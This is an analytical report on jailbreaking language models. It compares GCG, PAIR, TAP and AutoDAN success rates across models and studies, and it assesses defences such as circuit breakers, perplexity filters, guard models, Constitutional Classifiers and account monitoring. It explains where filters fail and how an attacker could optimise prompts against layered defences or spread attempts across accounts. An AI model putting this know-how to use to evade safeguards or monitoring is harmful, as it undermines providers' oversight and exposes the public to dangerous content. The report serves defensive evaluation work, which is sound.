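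Circuit breakers barely affect MT-Bench scores, but Wertheizer and colleagues found that the method can seriously impair a model's replies to harmless prompts. They retrained models with circuit breakers using the published recipe and tested them on OR-Bench Hard, a set of such prompts. Llama 3 gave garbled replies to 77.1% of them, and Mistral to 22.1%. The original team's released Mistral model did worse, at 83.1%, so careless retraining probably doesn't explain the problem in Mistral.

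A test that counts only refusals would miss this garbling. Llama 3's refusal rate on the same prompts fell from 66.0% to 17.4% after the retraining, which looks like an improvement until one reads the replies. MT-Bench scores can also mislead. In Wertheizer and colleagues' tests, the released Llama 3 model scored 7.20 against 6.44 for the original, apparently because it kept writing past the end of its answers and the judge gave longer answers higher scores. Wertheizer and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but anyone can check for garbling by reading the replies. OR-Bench prompts are unusually close to harmful ones, so ordinary users would presumably see the problem less often.

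### How breakable are Llama 3 and Mistral?

Wertheizer and colleagues report that GCG, run directly on each model, succeeded on 5% of requests for Llama 3 8B and 77% for Mistral 7B. They attribute Llama 3's low rate to Meta's safety training and say it is consistent with published benchmarks, but several other measurements of Llama 3's rate are much higher.

| Study | Requests | Search and judge | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
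|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wertheizer and colleagues, main run | 100 from AdvBench | 500 steps; written rules, then a judge model for unclear cases | 5% | 77% |
| Wertheizer and colleagues, second run | 100 from AdvBench | 500 steps with different code; same judge | 2% | 76% |
| Najmuldeen and Mousavi | 50 from HarmBench | 150 steps; HarmBench judge | 28% | Not tested |
| Geisler and colleagues | 200 from HarmBench | GCG's main settings; judge model | 35% | Not tested |
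| Zou, Phan and colleagues | HarmBench | HarmBench's version of GCG and its judge | 44.5% | 88.7% |

The number of steps can't explain the gap, because Najmuldeen and Mousavi got 28% with less than a third of the steps that produced 5%.

Differences between the judges explain some of the gap. Wertheizer and colleagues checked several judges on 500 labelled replies. Their own judge missed 28% of the real jailbreaks, but correcting for that would only raise the 5% success rate to about 7%. HarmBench's judge made more errors in the other direction, flagging 28% of refusals and 13% of garbled replies as jailbreaks, so the higher figures may be inflated. But a stricter judge should lower the success rate of every attack, and PAIR succeeded on 50% of requests to Llama 3 in Wertheizer and colleagues' tests, compared with 18.7% in those of Zou, Phan and colleagues.

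The choice of requests doesn't explain the difference in results either. HarmBench's requests might be easier than AdvBench's, since Llama 3 complied with 12.4% of them without any attack. But when Wertheizer and colleagues also used HarmBench requests and checked the replies by hand, GCG succeeded on only 1% of them against Llama 3 and 15% against Mistral. Their set included requests for copyrighted text, which rarely succeed, but that can't account for a gap between 15% and 88.7%.

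Software details may matter more than any of these. The success rate on Vicuna 7B rose from 5% to 86% between Wertheizer and colleagues' two runs, although both used the same number of steps, candidates and suffix tokens. Their target opening, "Sure, here is", may also matter, because Zhu and colleagues found that GCG works far better on Llama 3 with other openings.

Every study that tested both Mistral and Llama 3 found Mistral much easier to jailbreak, so that ranking is reliable. The 5% figure is a poor estimate of how hard Llama 3 is to jailbreak, because in the same paper PAIR and TAP each succeeded on half the requests using only the text of the model's replies.

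### Reasoning about the rules

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers can train it to use those steps to recall its written safety rules, work out which ones apply and decide whether to comply with the request. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. The model first produces examples with the rules in its prompt, then trains on those examples with the rules removed, so that it has to recall them. Further training rewards final answers that follow the rules.

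In principle, this makes GCG attacks harder, because the model no longer begins its output with the target opening and the suffix must still work after however many steps come first. OpenAI says it used this training for its open gpt-oss models, which may partly explain why GCG rarely worked on gpt-oss-20b in Tan and colleagues' short searches. Nobody can tell how much of the resistance comes from this training without a copy of the model that lacked it.

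OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of reasoning time separately in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer and changed nothing else, neither training the models against the attacks nor telling them about the attacks. Many of the tests used arithmetic, where success is unambiguous. The model had to solve a problem and ignore any text between two markers, where the attacker could write anything. The attacker tried to make the model answer with 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer.

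The attacks included very long prompts full of examples, a second language model that had up to 25 attempts, and a method related to GCG that optimises embeddings instead of tokens. In another test, the model looked up a fact on a web page containing hidden instructions. In many of these cases, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some, it rose at first, perhaps because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

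More reasoning did not reliably help with harmful requests, the kind that matter for jailbreaks. The attacking model often found a wording that the rules didn't clearly forbid answering, and more reasoning time then did not lower its success rate. Human reviewers also struggled to agree on these cases. For example, they might disagree about whether a reply about plagiarism gives general information or enough detail to help someone cheat. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, for whom more time helps in applying a clear law but doesn't make a vague law clearer.

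Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, more robust, but only while the reasoning stayed hidden. When the attacker could read it, longer reasoning made the models consistently less robust, because it gives harmful content more places to appear. If each step had a 1% chance of containing harmful content, the chance of some appearing would be about 10% over ten steps and 63% over a hundred. A provider that hides its model's reasoning gets the benefit without most of this risk, although Wu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning.

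The other condition is that the model must already be somewhat robust. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), an open model that reads images gained little from extra reasoning when researchers attacked it with altered images. It gained much more after they trained its image-processing part to resist such attacks. If the same holds for text, reasoning would add to the other kinds of training in this section but could not replace them.

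### What developers have disclosed

Commercial developers say much less about their training than academic researchers do. Zaremba and colleagues describe the general practice as "whack-a-mole", in which developers train models against known attacks and attackers then find new ones. Developers have therefore probably trained commercial models on GCG-style suffixes, which have been public since 2023, though this doesn't show that any developer runs GCG inside its training loop, as R2D2 does.

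Astra refused more often than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests. This is better evidence that a commercial model itself has changed, because the tests count the model's own refusals. But the tests are OpenAI's own, and they don't show which part of the training caused the increase or how either model would do against GCG.

Outsiders can only infer from a model's behaviour whether its developer uses methods like R2D2 or circuit breakers. Some commercial models' behaviour resembles that of models trained with R2D2. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o resisted gibberish suffixes, but readable prompts succeeded more than half the time. Poor transfer could also explain this pattern, because a suffix depends on exact tokens, while a readable prompt depends mostly on its meaning.

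Wertheizer and colleagues' own defence shows that a model can resist most transferred suffixes and still be vulnerable to a direct search. The defence trains a model so that its activations on harmful prompts no longer resemble those of another model. On Mistral, this cut the success rate of 2,000 ready-made suffixes, nearly all from other models, from 36% to about 1%. When they ran GCG afresh on the defended weights, it still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 76%. Outsiders can run only the first test on a closed commercial model, so they could easily mistake resistance to transferred suffixes for resistance to a direct search.

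## What do input and output filters add?

A suffix that gets past a model's safety training can still fail on a commercial service if a filter blocks the prompt or the reply. Most published success rates for GCG come from open models without filters, so they don't measure this part of the defence.

### The perplexity filter

GCG's suffixes look like gibberish, and a program can measure this using perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. For a prompt of *n* tokens,

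log(perplexity) = −(1/*n*) × sum of log p(each token | the tokens before it)

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold. A perplexity of 20 means that the model gave the tokens in the prompt an average probability of 1 in 20, using the geometric mean.

Suppose a request for a pancake recipe has 20 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20, and the attacker adds 20 suffix tokens with a perplexity of 10,000. Because the formula averages logarithms, the whole prompt has a perplexity of √(20 × 10,000), or about 447. If the request had 180 ordinary tokens, the perplexity would be only about 37, and the filter could easily miss the suffix. A windowed filter avoids this by checking short stretches of the prompt separately, so a window over the suffix alone has a perplexity of 10,000 however long the rest of the prompt is.

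Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both versions in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, soon after GCG appeared. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench and used windows of ten tokens. Across five open models, the basic filter let through at most 1% of GCG prompts and the windowed filter let through none. When they also optimised the suffixes for low perplexity, they struggled to find any that still worked. But the basic filter also blocked 6% of ordinary prompts on average, and the windowed filter 9%. Jain and colleagues considered these error rates far too high for a real service and suggested checking flagged prompts further instead of rejecting them.

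Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *SoK*, which compares 13 filters and similar defences on Llama 3 8B. Their perplexity filter let through 62% of GCG prompts. They set the threshold in the same way but with a different set of requests, and one oddly worded request is enough to raise it. Their filter also blocked fewer harmless prompts than any of the other 12 defences, which suggests the threshold was loose.

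No perplexity threshold would help much against readable prompts. The same filter let through every AutoDAN and TAP prompt, and PAIR's prompts are just as fluent. Perplexity measures how predictable the wording is, which has little to do with what the prompt asks for. "Write a scene in which a chef teaches an apprentice to make pancakes" is ordinary English, so a filter strict enough to block it would also block most normal traffic.

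### Changing the prompt before the model reads it

GCG tunes a suffix to an exact sequence of tokens, so small changes can break it. A defence called SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and goes by the majority of the replies. If each character had a 10% chance of changing, a 100-character suffix would survive intact about three times in 100,000. The model could still understand an ordinary request with a few changed characters, such as one for a "pancaje recipw".

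In the tests by Wang and colleagues, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 13% to 2%. TAP's rate was almost unchanged (13% to 14%), presumably because its prompts work through their meaning, which survives a few typos. Averaged over nine attacks, SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 24% to 30%. Without one attack that is spread over several messages, the average would have stayed at about 23–24%. The defence also has to run the model several times for every prompt, including harmless ones.

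Another option is to have a second model paraphrase the prompt. When Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for this, GCG's success rate on Vicuna 7B fell from 79% to 5%, the same as for requests with no suffix. On Guanaco 7B it fell from 96% to 33%, also close to the no-suffix rate. Paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect but did not protect a model that already complied with plain requests. Sometimes the paraphraser answered the question instead of rewording it, and the model then thanked the user for the information. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by roughly 10–15%.

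Jain and colleagues also tried splitting tokens into smaller ones, so that "studying" might become "study" and "ing". This was less effective and only cut GCG's success rate to 52% on both models. It also made Vicuna comply with plain harmful requests more often (11% of the time, up from 6%), perhaps because its safety training had mostly covered text split in the usual way.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model trained to label text as safe or harmful. Because it responds to what the text means, it can catch readable prompts as well as gibberish. Wang and colleagues measured how many attack prompts got past several input filters, using 100 requests per attack.

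| Input filter | GCG | AutoDAN | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 62% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 48% | 46% |
| Prompt Guard | 8% | 42% | 94% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| GuardReasoner | 0% | 1% | 7% |

The best guard models stopped nearly every attack here, but their speed and memory use vary. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and as an input filter it was among the slowest of the defences and used the most memory. Prompt Guard is a small classifier that adds almost no delay. It caught most GCG prompts but missed nearly all TAP prompts.

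Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, where Prompt Guard flagged 94–100% of the AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP prompts aimed at three open models. One possible reason is that the two teams counted Prompt Guard's separate labels for jailbreaks and injected instructions differently. Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack they tried can be detected by at least one filter. But a provider has to choose its filters before knowing which attack is coming, and each extra filter blocks more harmless prompts.

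Guard models also do worse on attacks that differ from their training data. Young (2025) tested ten of them in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The most accurate, Qwen3Guard 8B, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public collections but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Young suspects that the public prompts were in its training data. The new prompts were probably harder too, because many presented harmful requests as research or business tasks. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's accuracy was only 6.5 percentage points lower on the new prompts. Two of the ten models sometimes produced harmful content instead of classifying the prompt.

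*DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar weakness in Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, whose detection rates fell by 24–37% when attackers disguised harmful requests with known handwritten methods. Further training on such disguises raised Llama Guard's detection rate from 58% to 92%, though the team was promoting its own version of the filter. The study does not test GCG directly, but it suggests that a filter's success against published attacks does not reliably predict how it will handle new ones.

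False positive rates depend just as much on the test. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4 wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless prompts, Prompt Guard 0.6% and OpenAI's moderation service 2.2%. On OR-Bench, where the harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, the worst defence Wang and colleagues tested wrongly flagged 22%.

### Should a filter read the prompt or the reply?

Output filters arguably matter most, because an attacker can disguise a prompt in many ways, but a useful reply has to contain the harmful information. A GCG suffix appears only in the prompt, so if the attack works, the output filter checks harmful information in plain text, which is much easier to recognise than an unfamiliar string of tokens.

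The measurements don't clearly favour filtering prompts over filtering replies, or the reverse. When Wang and colleagues tested the same guard models in both roles, the average success rates over nine attacks were nearly the same: 14.3% with prompts filtered and 15.8% with replies filtered for WildGuard, 13.5% and 14.1% for GuardReasoner, and 22.7% and 22.5% for Llama Guard. One adaptive attack spread over several messages raised these averages because it still succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

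If a filter reads only the reply, an attacker may be able to evade it by getting the model to disguise what it writes. Waiting for the complete reply before checking it also causes a delay. A provider can reduce these problems by reading the reply together with the prompt and checking it as the model produces it, and Anthropic has tried both methods.

### Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, describes filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters are based on a constitution, a written list of what they should block and allow. For the pancake ban, it might restrict recipes and cooking times but permit the history of pancakes and the chemistry of flour. A model without safety training writes many prompts and replies in each category. The developers translate and paraphrase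 these, combine them with known jailbreaks, and have another model invent new attacks. They train an input classifier and an output classifier on the results, adding harmless conversations to limit false alarms.

After every token, the output classifier scores how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the service stops the reply. Suppose the classifier treated pancake recipes as harmful. "Pancakes are popular in many countries" might score 0.01, and the score might pass the threshold at "take two cups of flour". The user would see the first sentence but not the recipe.

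The paper tests two systems whose results are easy to confuse. The first was a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic paid outsiders to attack. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody submitted one that drew answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it too impractical to use as a product.

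The second system was much more practical. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests using kinds of attack absent from its training data, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to below 5%. These tests were much easier to pass than thousands of hours of human attacks, and the paper doesn't show that any one system combined the prototype's resistance to those attacks with a low refusal rate.

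Sharma and colleagues also added the layers one at a time and tested each combination on a sample of the prompts people had sent to the prototype. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier lowered this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. Safety training made little difference on these prompts, and most of the measured reduction came from the input classifier. The test doesn't show how well the output classifier would have done alone, but in the automated tests, output classifiers did better than input classifiers.

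### Reading the exchange as a whole

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described the next generation of filters. Attackers had got past the earlier ones by disguising or breaking up the harmful content so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful alone. Two such attacks also left the attacker with a less capable model. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other, a relative loss, or "jailbreak tax", of 56% and 34%.

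The solution was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with its prompt. To reduce the computation this requires, the final system first uses a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations the guarded model already computes. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of their scores to determine whether to block the reply.

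Training such a probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. A reply about the banned pancakes and one about an omelette might both start with cracking eggs, and ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on that shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, so it wasn't penalised for rating the opening as harmless. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd token wouldn't block a reply.

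People attacked four versions. A flaw counts as high-risk if an attack gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Queries per high-risk flaw | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 53,000 (13 found) | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 113,000 (2 found) | 0.038% | 150% |
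| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 114,000 (5 found) | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 (1 found) | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The compute figures are relative to the first row, not to the compute used by the guarded model. If the older filters added about 23.7% to the guarded model's compute, the final system would add less than 1%.

The improvements in refusals and cost are large and convincing, but the improvement in security is less certain because people found only one flaw in the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. At the older filters' rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The versions also guarded different models. No one in the paid programme got the final system to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version in the table, using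 automated tools and a lot of effort.

Low refusal rates matter because attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 10,000 is a jailbreak attempt and a filter catches 95% of these attempts. In a million requests, it would catch 95. If it also wrongly blocked 0.38% of harmless requests, it would raise 3,800 false alarms, and only 2% of the blocked requests would be attacks. If it wrongly blocked 0.05%, it would raise 500 false alarms, and 16% of the blocked requests would be attacks.

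Both papers come from the company that sells the guarded models and cover only a few dangerous subjects. They don't show how well Claude resists optimised prompts on other subjects, where a provider may rely on weaker filters or on safety training alone.

### Stacked layers

Suppose 20% of an attacker's prompts get past the model's safety training, 10% get past the input filter and 10% of the resulting replies get past the output filter. If the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.2% of the time. If they all fail on the same prompts, it succeeds 10% of the time, 50 times as often.

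We can check this assumption against results from Xin and colleagues, who ran Llama Guard on both prompts and replies for attacks on Mistral 7B. Without a filter, 94–98% of these attacks succeeded. The last column is the product of the two separate pass rates.

| Attack | Prompt passes | Reply passes | Both pass | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 33% | 19% | 13% | 6% |
| PAIR | 13% | 24% | 9% | 3% |
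| TAP | 13% | 31% | 8% | 4% |

Two to three times as many attacks got through as would be expected if the filters failed independently. Using the same guard model twice probably makes this worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two separate classifiers tended to make similar mistakes, while the probe's mistakes differed more from theirs, so combining the probe with a classifier reduced successful attacks much more than combining two classifiers did.

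The 10% pass rates come from prompts that were not optimised against the filters, so multiplying them is a poor way to estimate the success of an attacker who gets feedback from every layer. That attacker can score each candidate prompt by whether it passes all the layers and keep the ones that do. If this raised the two filters' pass rates from 10% to 80% and 50%, the attack would succeed 8% of the time, 40 times the original estimate.

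### Account monitoring

Even a 0.2% success rate offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. With 1,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 86%. But nearly all of those attempts fail, and the provider can count the failures.

A filter that occasionally misjudges single prompts can still be very reliable at identifying attackers' accounts if flags are counted across requests. If it wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary requests, independently, the chance of five or more flags in a user's next 100 requests is about one in 400 million. A chemist or security researcher would presumably get more false flags. An attacker whose prompts trigger the filter 90% of the time would probably reach five flags within six attempts.

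If the filter flagged 90% of an attacker's queries and the provider closed each account after five flags, a full run of random search (10,000 queries) would take about 1,800 accounts. A full run of PAIR (90 queries) would take about 16, which is inconvenient but possible. Monitoring would do little to stop a GCG suffix that transfers on the first try, but it would hinder an attacker who has to test hundreds of suffixes to find one that works.

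Jain and colleagues suggested in 2023 that providers could use perplexity flags to identify malicious users. The safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic list for their current models show that both companies now look beyond single prompts, but the lists don't specify how many failed attempts an account can make before it loses access.

The tests of Constitutional Classifiers could understate how hard the complete service is to attack, because a provider might have stopped the participants much sooner on ordinary accounts. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active only if the classifiers had blocked them at least three times, and people spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype.

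## How far have success rates fallen?

In 2023, a single GCG suffix worked on between 24% and 80% of requests to OpenAI's models, depending on the model and the suffix. Recent tests of ordinary GCG on GPT-4 and later commercial models mostly report 6% or less. The size of the fall is uncertain because nearly every study uses its own requests, judge and number of attempts. Attacks that search for readable prompts have not clearly become less successful. *The Trojan Knowledge* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on one set of requests, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP each succeeded on more than three-quarters with Google's Gemini 2.5 models, but on about a tenth or fewer with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

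The table lists the main measurements by year of publication, although many of the models are older. It includes only results for older models from two of the recent studies. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, put GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 behind the same filter. Downey-Webb, Jogunola and Ajao (2025), in *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models*, sent prompts optimised on Llama 2 to the same two models. The table leaves out the ETH Zurich study, in which GCG worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time, because that study tested prompt injection.

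Readers can compare the rates within a row, and those in rows with the same letter, but not rates with different letters.

| | Year | Method | Models | Requests | Judge | Attempts per request | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | Transferred GCG suffix | GPT-4; Claude 1; Claude 2 | 388 from AdvBench | Reasonable attempt at the task | 1 | 29%; 38%; 2% | Zou and colleagues |
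| B | 2023 | TAP | GPT-4 Turbo | 50 from AdvBench | GPT-4 | 22.5 on average | 84% | Mehrotra and colleagues |
| C | 2024 | Transferred GCG suffixes | GPT-4 Turbo; Claude 2.1 | About 320 from HarmBench | HarmBench's judge | 1 | 22%; 3% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| C | 2024 | TAP | GPT-4 Turbo; Claude 2.1 | Same | Same | One search | 38%; 3% | Mazeika and colleagues |
| D | 2025 | GCG suffixes from Llama 2 | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 | 200 from SALAD-Bench | GPT-4 | 1 | 16%; 17% | Downey-Webb and colleagues |
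| D | 2025 | TAP prompts from Llama 2 | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 | Same | Same | 1 | 8%; 10% | Downey-Webb and colleagues |
| E | 2026 | GCG suffixes from Vicuna | GPT-3.5; GPT-4, both filtered | 100 from JailbreakBench | GPT-4.1 | 1 | 20%; 5% | Wu and colleagues |
| E | 2026 | PAIR | GPT-3.5; GPT-4, both filtered | Same | Same | Search of up to 90 | 23%; 31% | Wu and colleagues |
| F | 2026 | AutoDAN | Gemini 2.5 Flash; Gemini 2.5 Pro; Claude Haiku 4.5 | 126 from HarmBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash, full successes only | About 25 | 76.7%; 92.1%; 0.8% | Wei and colleagues |
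| F | 2026 | PAIR | Same | Same | Same | Up to 25 | 81.0%; 90.5%; 3.2% | Wei and colleagues |
| F | 2026 | TAP | Same | Same | Same | Up to about 16 | 82.4%; 84.9%; 10.4% | Wei and colleagues |
| G | 2026 | One persuasive message, no search | Claude Opus 4.8; Fable 5; Fable 5.1 | Harmful requests | At least four of five judges | 1 | 3.00%; 0.42%; 7.63% | Red-team study of Anthropic's models |
| H | 2026 | Cyber jailbreak tests | GPT-5.6 Sol; GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own | OpenAI | — | 41%; 8.5% (not refused) | OpenAI |

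### Why most of the rows are not comparable

An attack's success rate against the same model can vary widely between tests. On the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5, GCG suffixes worked on 43% of requests in tests by Mazeika and colleagues and 20% in tests by Wu and colleagues. The two teams used different requests, judges and suffixes, and only Wu's team added a filter. TAP's inventors reported an 84% success rate on GPT-4 Turbo, but its success rate on HarmBench was 38%.

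A made-up test shows how each condition can change the success rate. Suppose a developer has banned recipes, and a tester tries one attack on 100 requests. Sixty ask for a recipe outright, and the attack has a 2% chance of working on each. The other 40 supply a shopping list and ask what to do with it, which raises the chance to 20%. With one attempt per request and a perfect judge, the expected success rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2%. Each row below changes one condition and keeps the others the same.

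| Change | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% | 9.2% |
| Use only the 60 direct requests | 2% | 2% |
| Allow 25 attempts and count any success | 0.6 × (1 − 0.98²⁵) + 0.4 × (1 − 0.8²⁵) | 64% |
| Use a judge that wrongly passes 10% of failures | 9.2% + 10% × 90.8% | 18% |
| Add a filter that blocks 80% of successful attacks | 9.2% × 0.2 | 1.8% |

The model and the attack are the same throughout, yet the rate ranges from 1.8% to 64%.

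Success rates in real tests vary for the same reasons. Mazeika and colleagues' suffixes worked against the June 2023 version of GPT-4 for 15% of ordinary requests but 48% of requests that came with a passage of text for the model to use. Wei and colleagues tested AutoDAN on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it fully succeeded on 77% of their HarmBench requests but 46% of their 162 StrongREJECT requests.

The measured success rate depends on the judge, even for the same attack on the same model. When Wei's team replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, AutoDAN's success rate fell from 76.7% to 63.5%. They describe the variation between judges as about 5%, which understates this 13.2-point difference. Wu and colleagues compared three judge models with human raters. GPT-4.1 wrongly marked 12% of unhelpful replies as helpful and GPT-3.5 did so for 26%, while Llama 3 70B refused to give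 a rating almost half the time.

Success rates also depend on the length at which a tester cuts off the reply. Mazeika and colleagues found that this length could change the rates by up to 30% with judges that look for set phrases. They settled on 512 tokens, but Downey-Webb and colleagues later used 200 and Wu's team used 150.

Tests of the same method can also differ greatly in how much searching they allow. Downey-Webb's settings for AutoDAN allow 20 generations of 50 prompts, or 1,000 prompts, whereas Wei's allow about 25. Wei's version of TAP could send about 16 prompts per request, compared with more than 300 in the original. These short searches kept the amount of searching similar across methods, but a full-length TAP search would probably succeed on more than 10% of requests to Claude Haiku 4.5.

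### The same attacks on successive models

Running identical tests on successive versions of a model avoids most of these problems. Mazeika and colleagues did this for three lines of commercial models from 2023. The arrows point from older to newer versions.

| Attack | GPT-3.5, June → November | GPT-4, June → GPT-4 Turbo, November | Claude 1 → 2 → 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 22.2% → 33.8% | 20.9% → 9.7% | 5.6% → 1.9% → 1.9% |
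| Transferred GCG suffixes | 38.6% → 42.6% | 22.5% → 22.3% | 12.5% → 3.0% → 2.9% |
| PAIR | 47.8% → 36.3% | 39.4% → 33.8% | 10.9% → 4.1% → 2.2% |
| TAP | 49.2% → 38.9% | 43.3% → 37.6% | 7.8% → 1.3% → 2.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 24.7% → 3.1% | 12.1% → 2.6% | 2.8% → 0.2% → 0.2% |

Only Claude became more resistant to every attack in the table. Most of the change came between Claude 1 and Claude 2, when the success rates fell by between 60% and 95%. Zou and colleagues saw a similar drop between the same two models, from 38% to 2% for one suffix. Claude 2.1 was about as hard to jailbreak as Claude 2.

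GCG did not become less effective on OpenAI's models during these months. PAIR and TAP lost between an eighth and a quarter of their successes, and handwritten jailbreaks lost 80–90%. This would make sense if OpenAI had trained its models to refuse well-known handwritten jailbreaks, which people reuse word for word. PAIR and TAP generate new prompts each time, so training on old ones would help less.

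Without any attack, the newer GPT-3.5 complied with a third of requests, up from 22% for the older version, so GCG's higher success rate may only reflect a more compliant model. GPT-4 Turbo complied with half as many plain requests as the older GPT-4, but suffixes worked on it just as often, so they raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 2 on the older model.

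GCG's overall success rate on GPT-4 stayed flat because it rose from 15% to 21% on ordinary requests but fell from 13% to 6% on requests for copyrighted text. A test without the copyright requests would have shown GPT-4 becoming more vulnerable to GCG.

These measurements end in November 2023, and none of the later studies in the first table continues them. They are good evidence that Claude improved early and that OpenAI's models hadn't yet become resistant to new suffixes, but they can't show when or by how much GCG's success rate on OpenAI's models fell.

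### Readable prompts on Gemini and Claude

Wei and colleagues provide the best recent comparison of AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP, because they used one judge and similar query budgets for all three. The requests came from HarmBench and covered chemical and biological weapons, drugs, cybercrime and other illegal activities. The judge sorted replies into refusals, vague answers, partial successes and full successes. A full success had to be detailed and specific enough to achieve the harmful goal.

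On Gemini, all three searches succeeded far more often than plain requests. Without an attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash fully complied with 15% of the HarmBench requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 22%. With PAIR, these rates rose to 81% and 91%. PAIR and TAP had similar success on the StrongREJECT requests, at 83–87% on both models.

Wei and colleagues say that success rates for prompt optimisation fell to "near 0%" on Claude Haiku 4.5. That is accurate for AutoDAN (0.8%) and roughly right for PAIR (3.2%), but it overstates the fall for TAP. TAP fully succeeded on 10.4% of the HarmBench requests, partly succeeded on another 12.0%, and fully succeeded on 12.4% of the StrongREJECT requests.

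Wei and colleagues attribute the lower rates to stronger alignment, but they compare models from different companies released within the same year, so the gap is also between developers, not over time. The results for Google's two models don't suggest that more capable models are safer, since AutoDAN and PAIR both succeeded more often on Gemini 2.5 Pro than on the smaller Flash.

Claude was already much harder to jailbreak than its competitors in 2023. PAIR and TAP succeeded on 2–3% of Mazeika and colleagues' requests to Claude 2.1, and on 35% and 40% of those to Google's first Gemini Pro. The newer figures are no lower for either company, and for Google they are more than twice as high. There is no sign here that readable prompts have become less effective since 2023. The comparison doesn't show that Gemini got worse, though, because the two studies used different requests and judges.

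These results have several other limitations:

- Wei and colleagues did not test GCG, so their figures say nothing directly about gibberish suffixes.
- The team could not see the commercial models' probabilities, which AutoDAN normally needs, so its AutoDAN results probably come from transferred prompts or a modified search.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash was a target, the final judge and the judge that guided PAIR. This could have inflated PAIR's success rate on Gemini. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the final judge, PAIR's rate on Flash rose to 88%, and TAP's rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 was still only 11%.
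- Human checks give the judge only modest support. Ten doctoral researchers rated 40 replies, and the correlation with the judge's ratings was 0.52 for those who saw only the prompts and replies. For those who also read the judge's reasoning, it was 0.90. Wei and colleagues think the reasoning made up for the raters' lack of expertise in chemistry and biology, but it may simply have persuaded them.

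The fourth model tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, is missing from the first table because it is open-weight, not a commercial service. AutoDAN and TAP fully succeeded on about 10% of the HarmBench requests to it. The PAIR result is unreliable because its four outcome shares add up to 139%.

### OpenAI's own tests

OpenAI's results are the clearest sign of recent improvement within one company's models. The share of cyber jailbreak requests that the model did not refuse fell from 41% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra. These figures could overstate how often the jailbreaks worked, because a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless.

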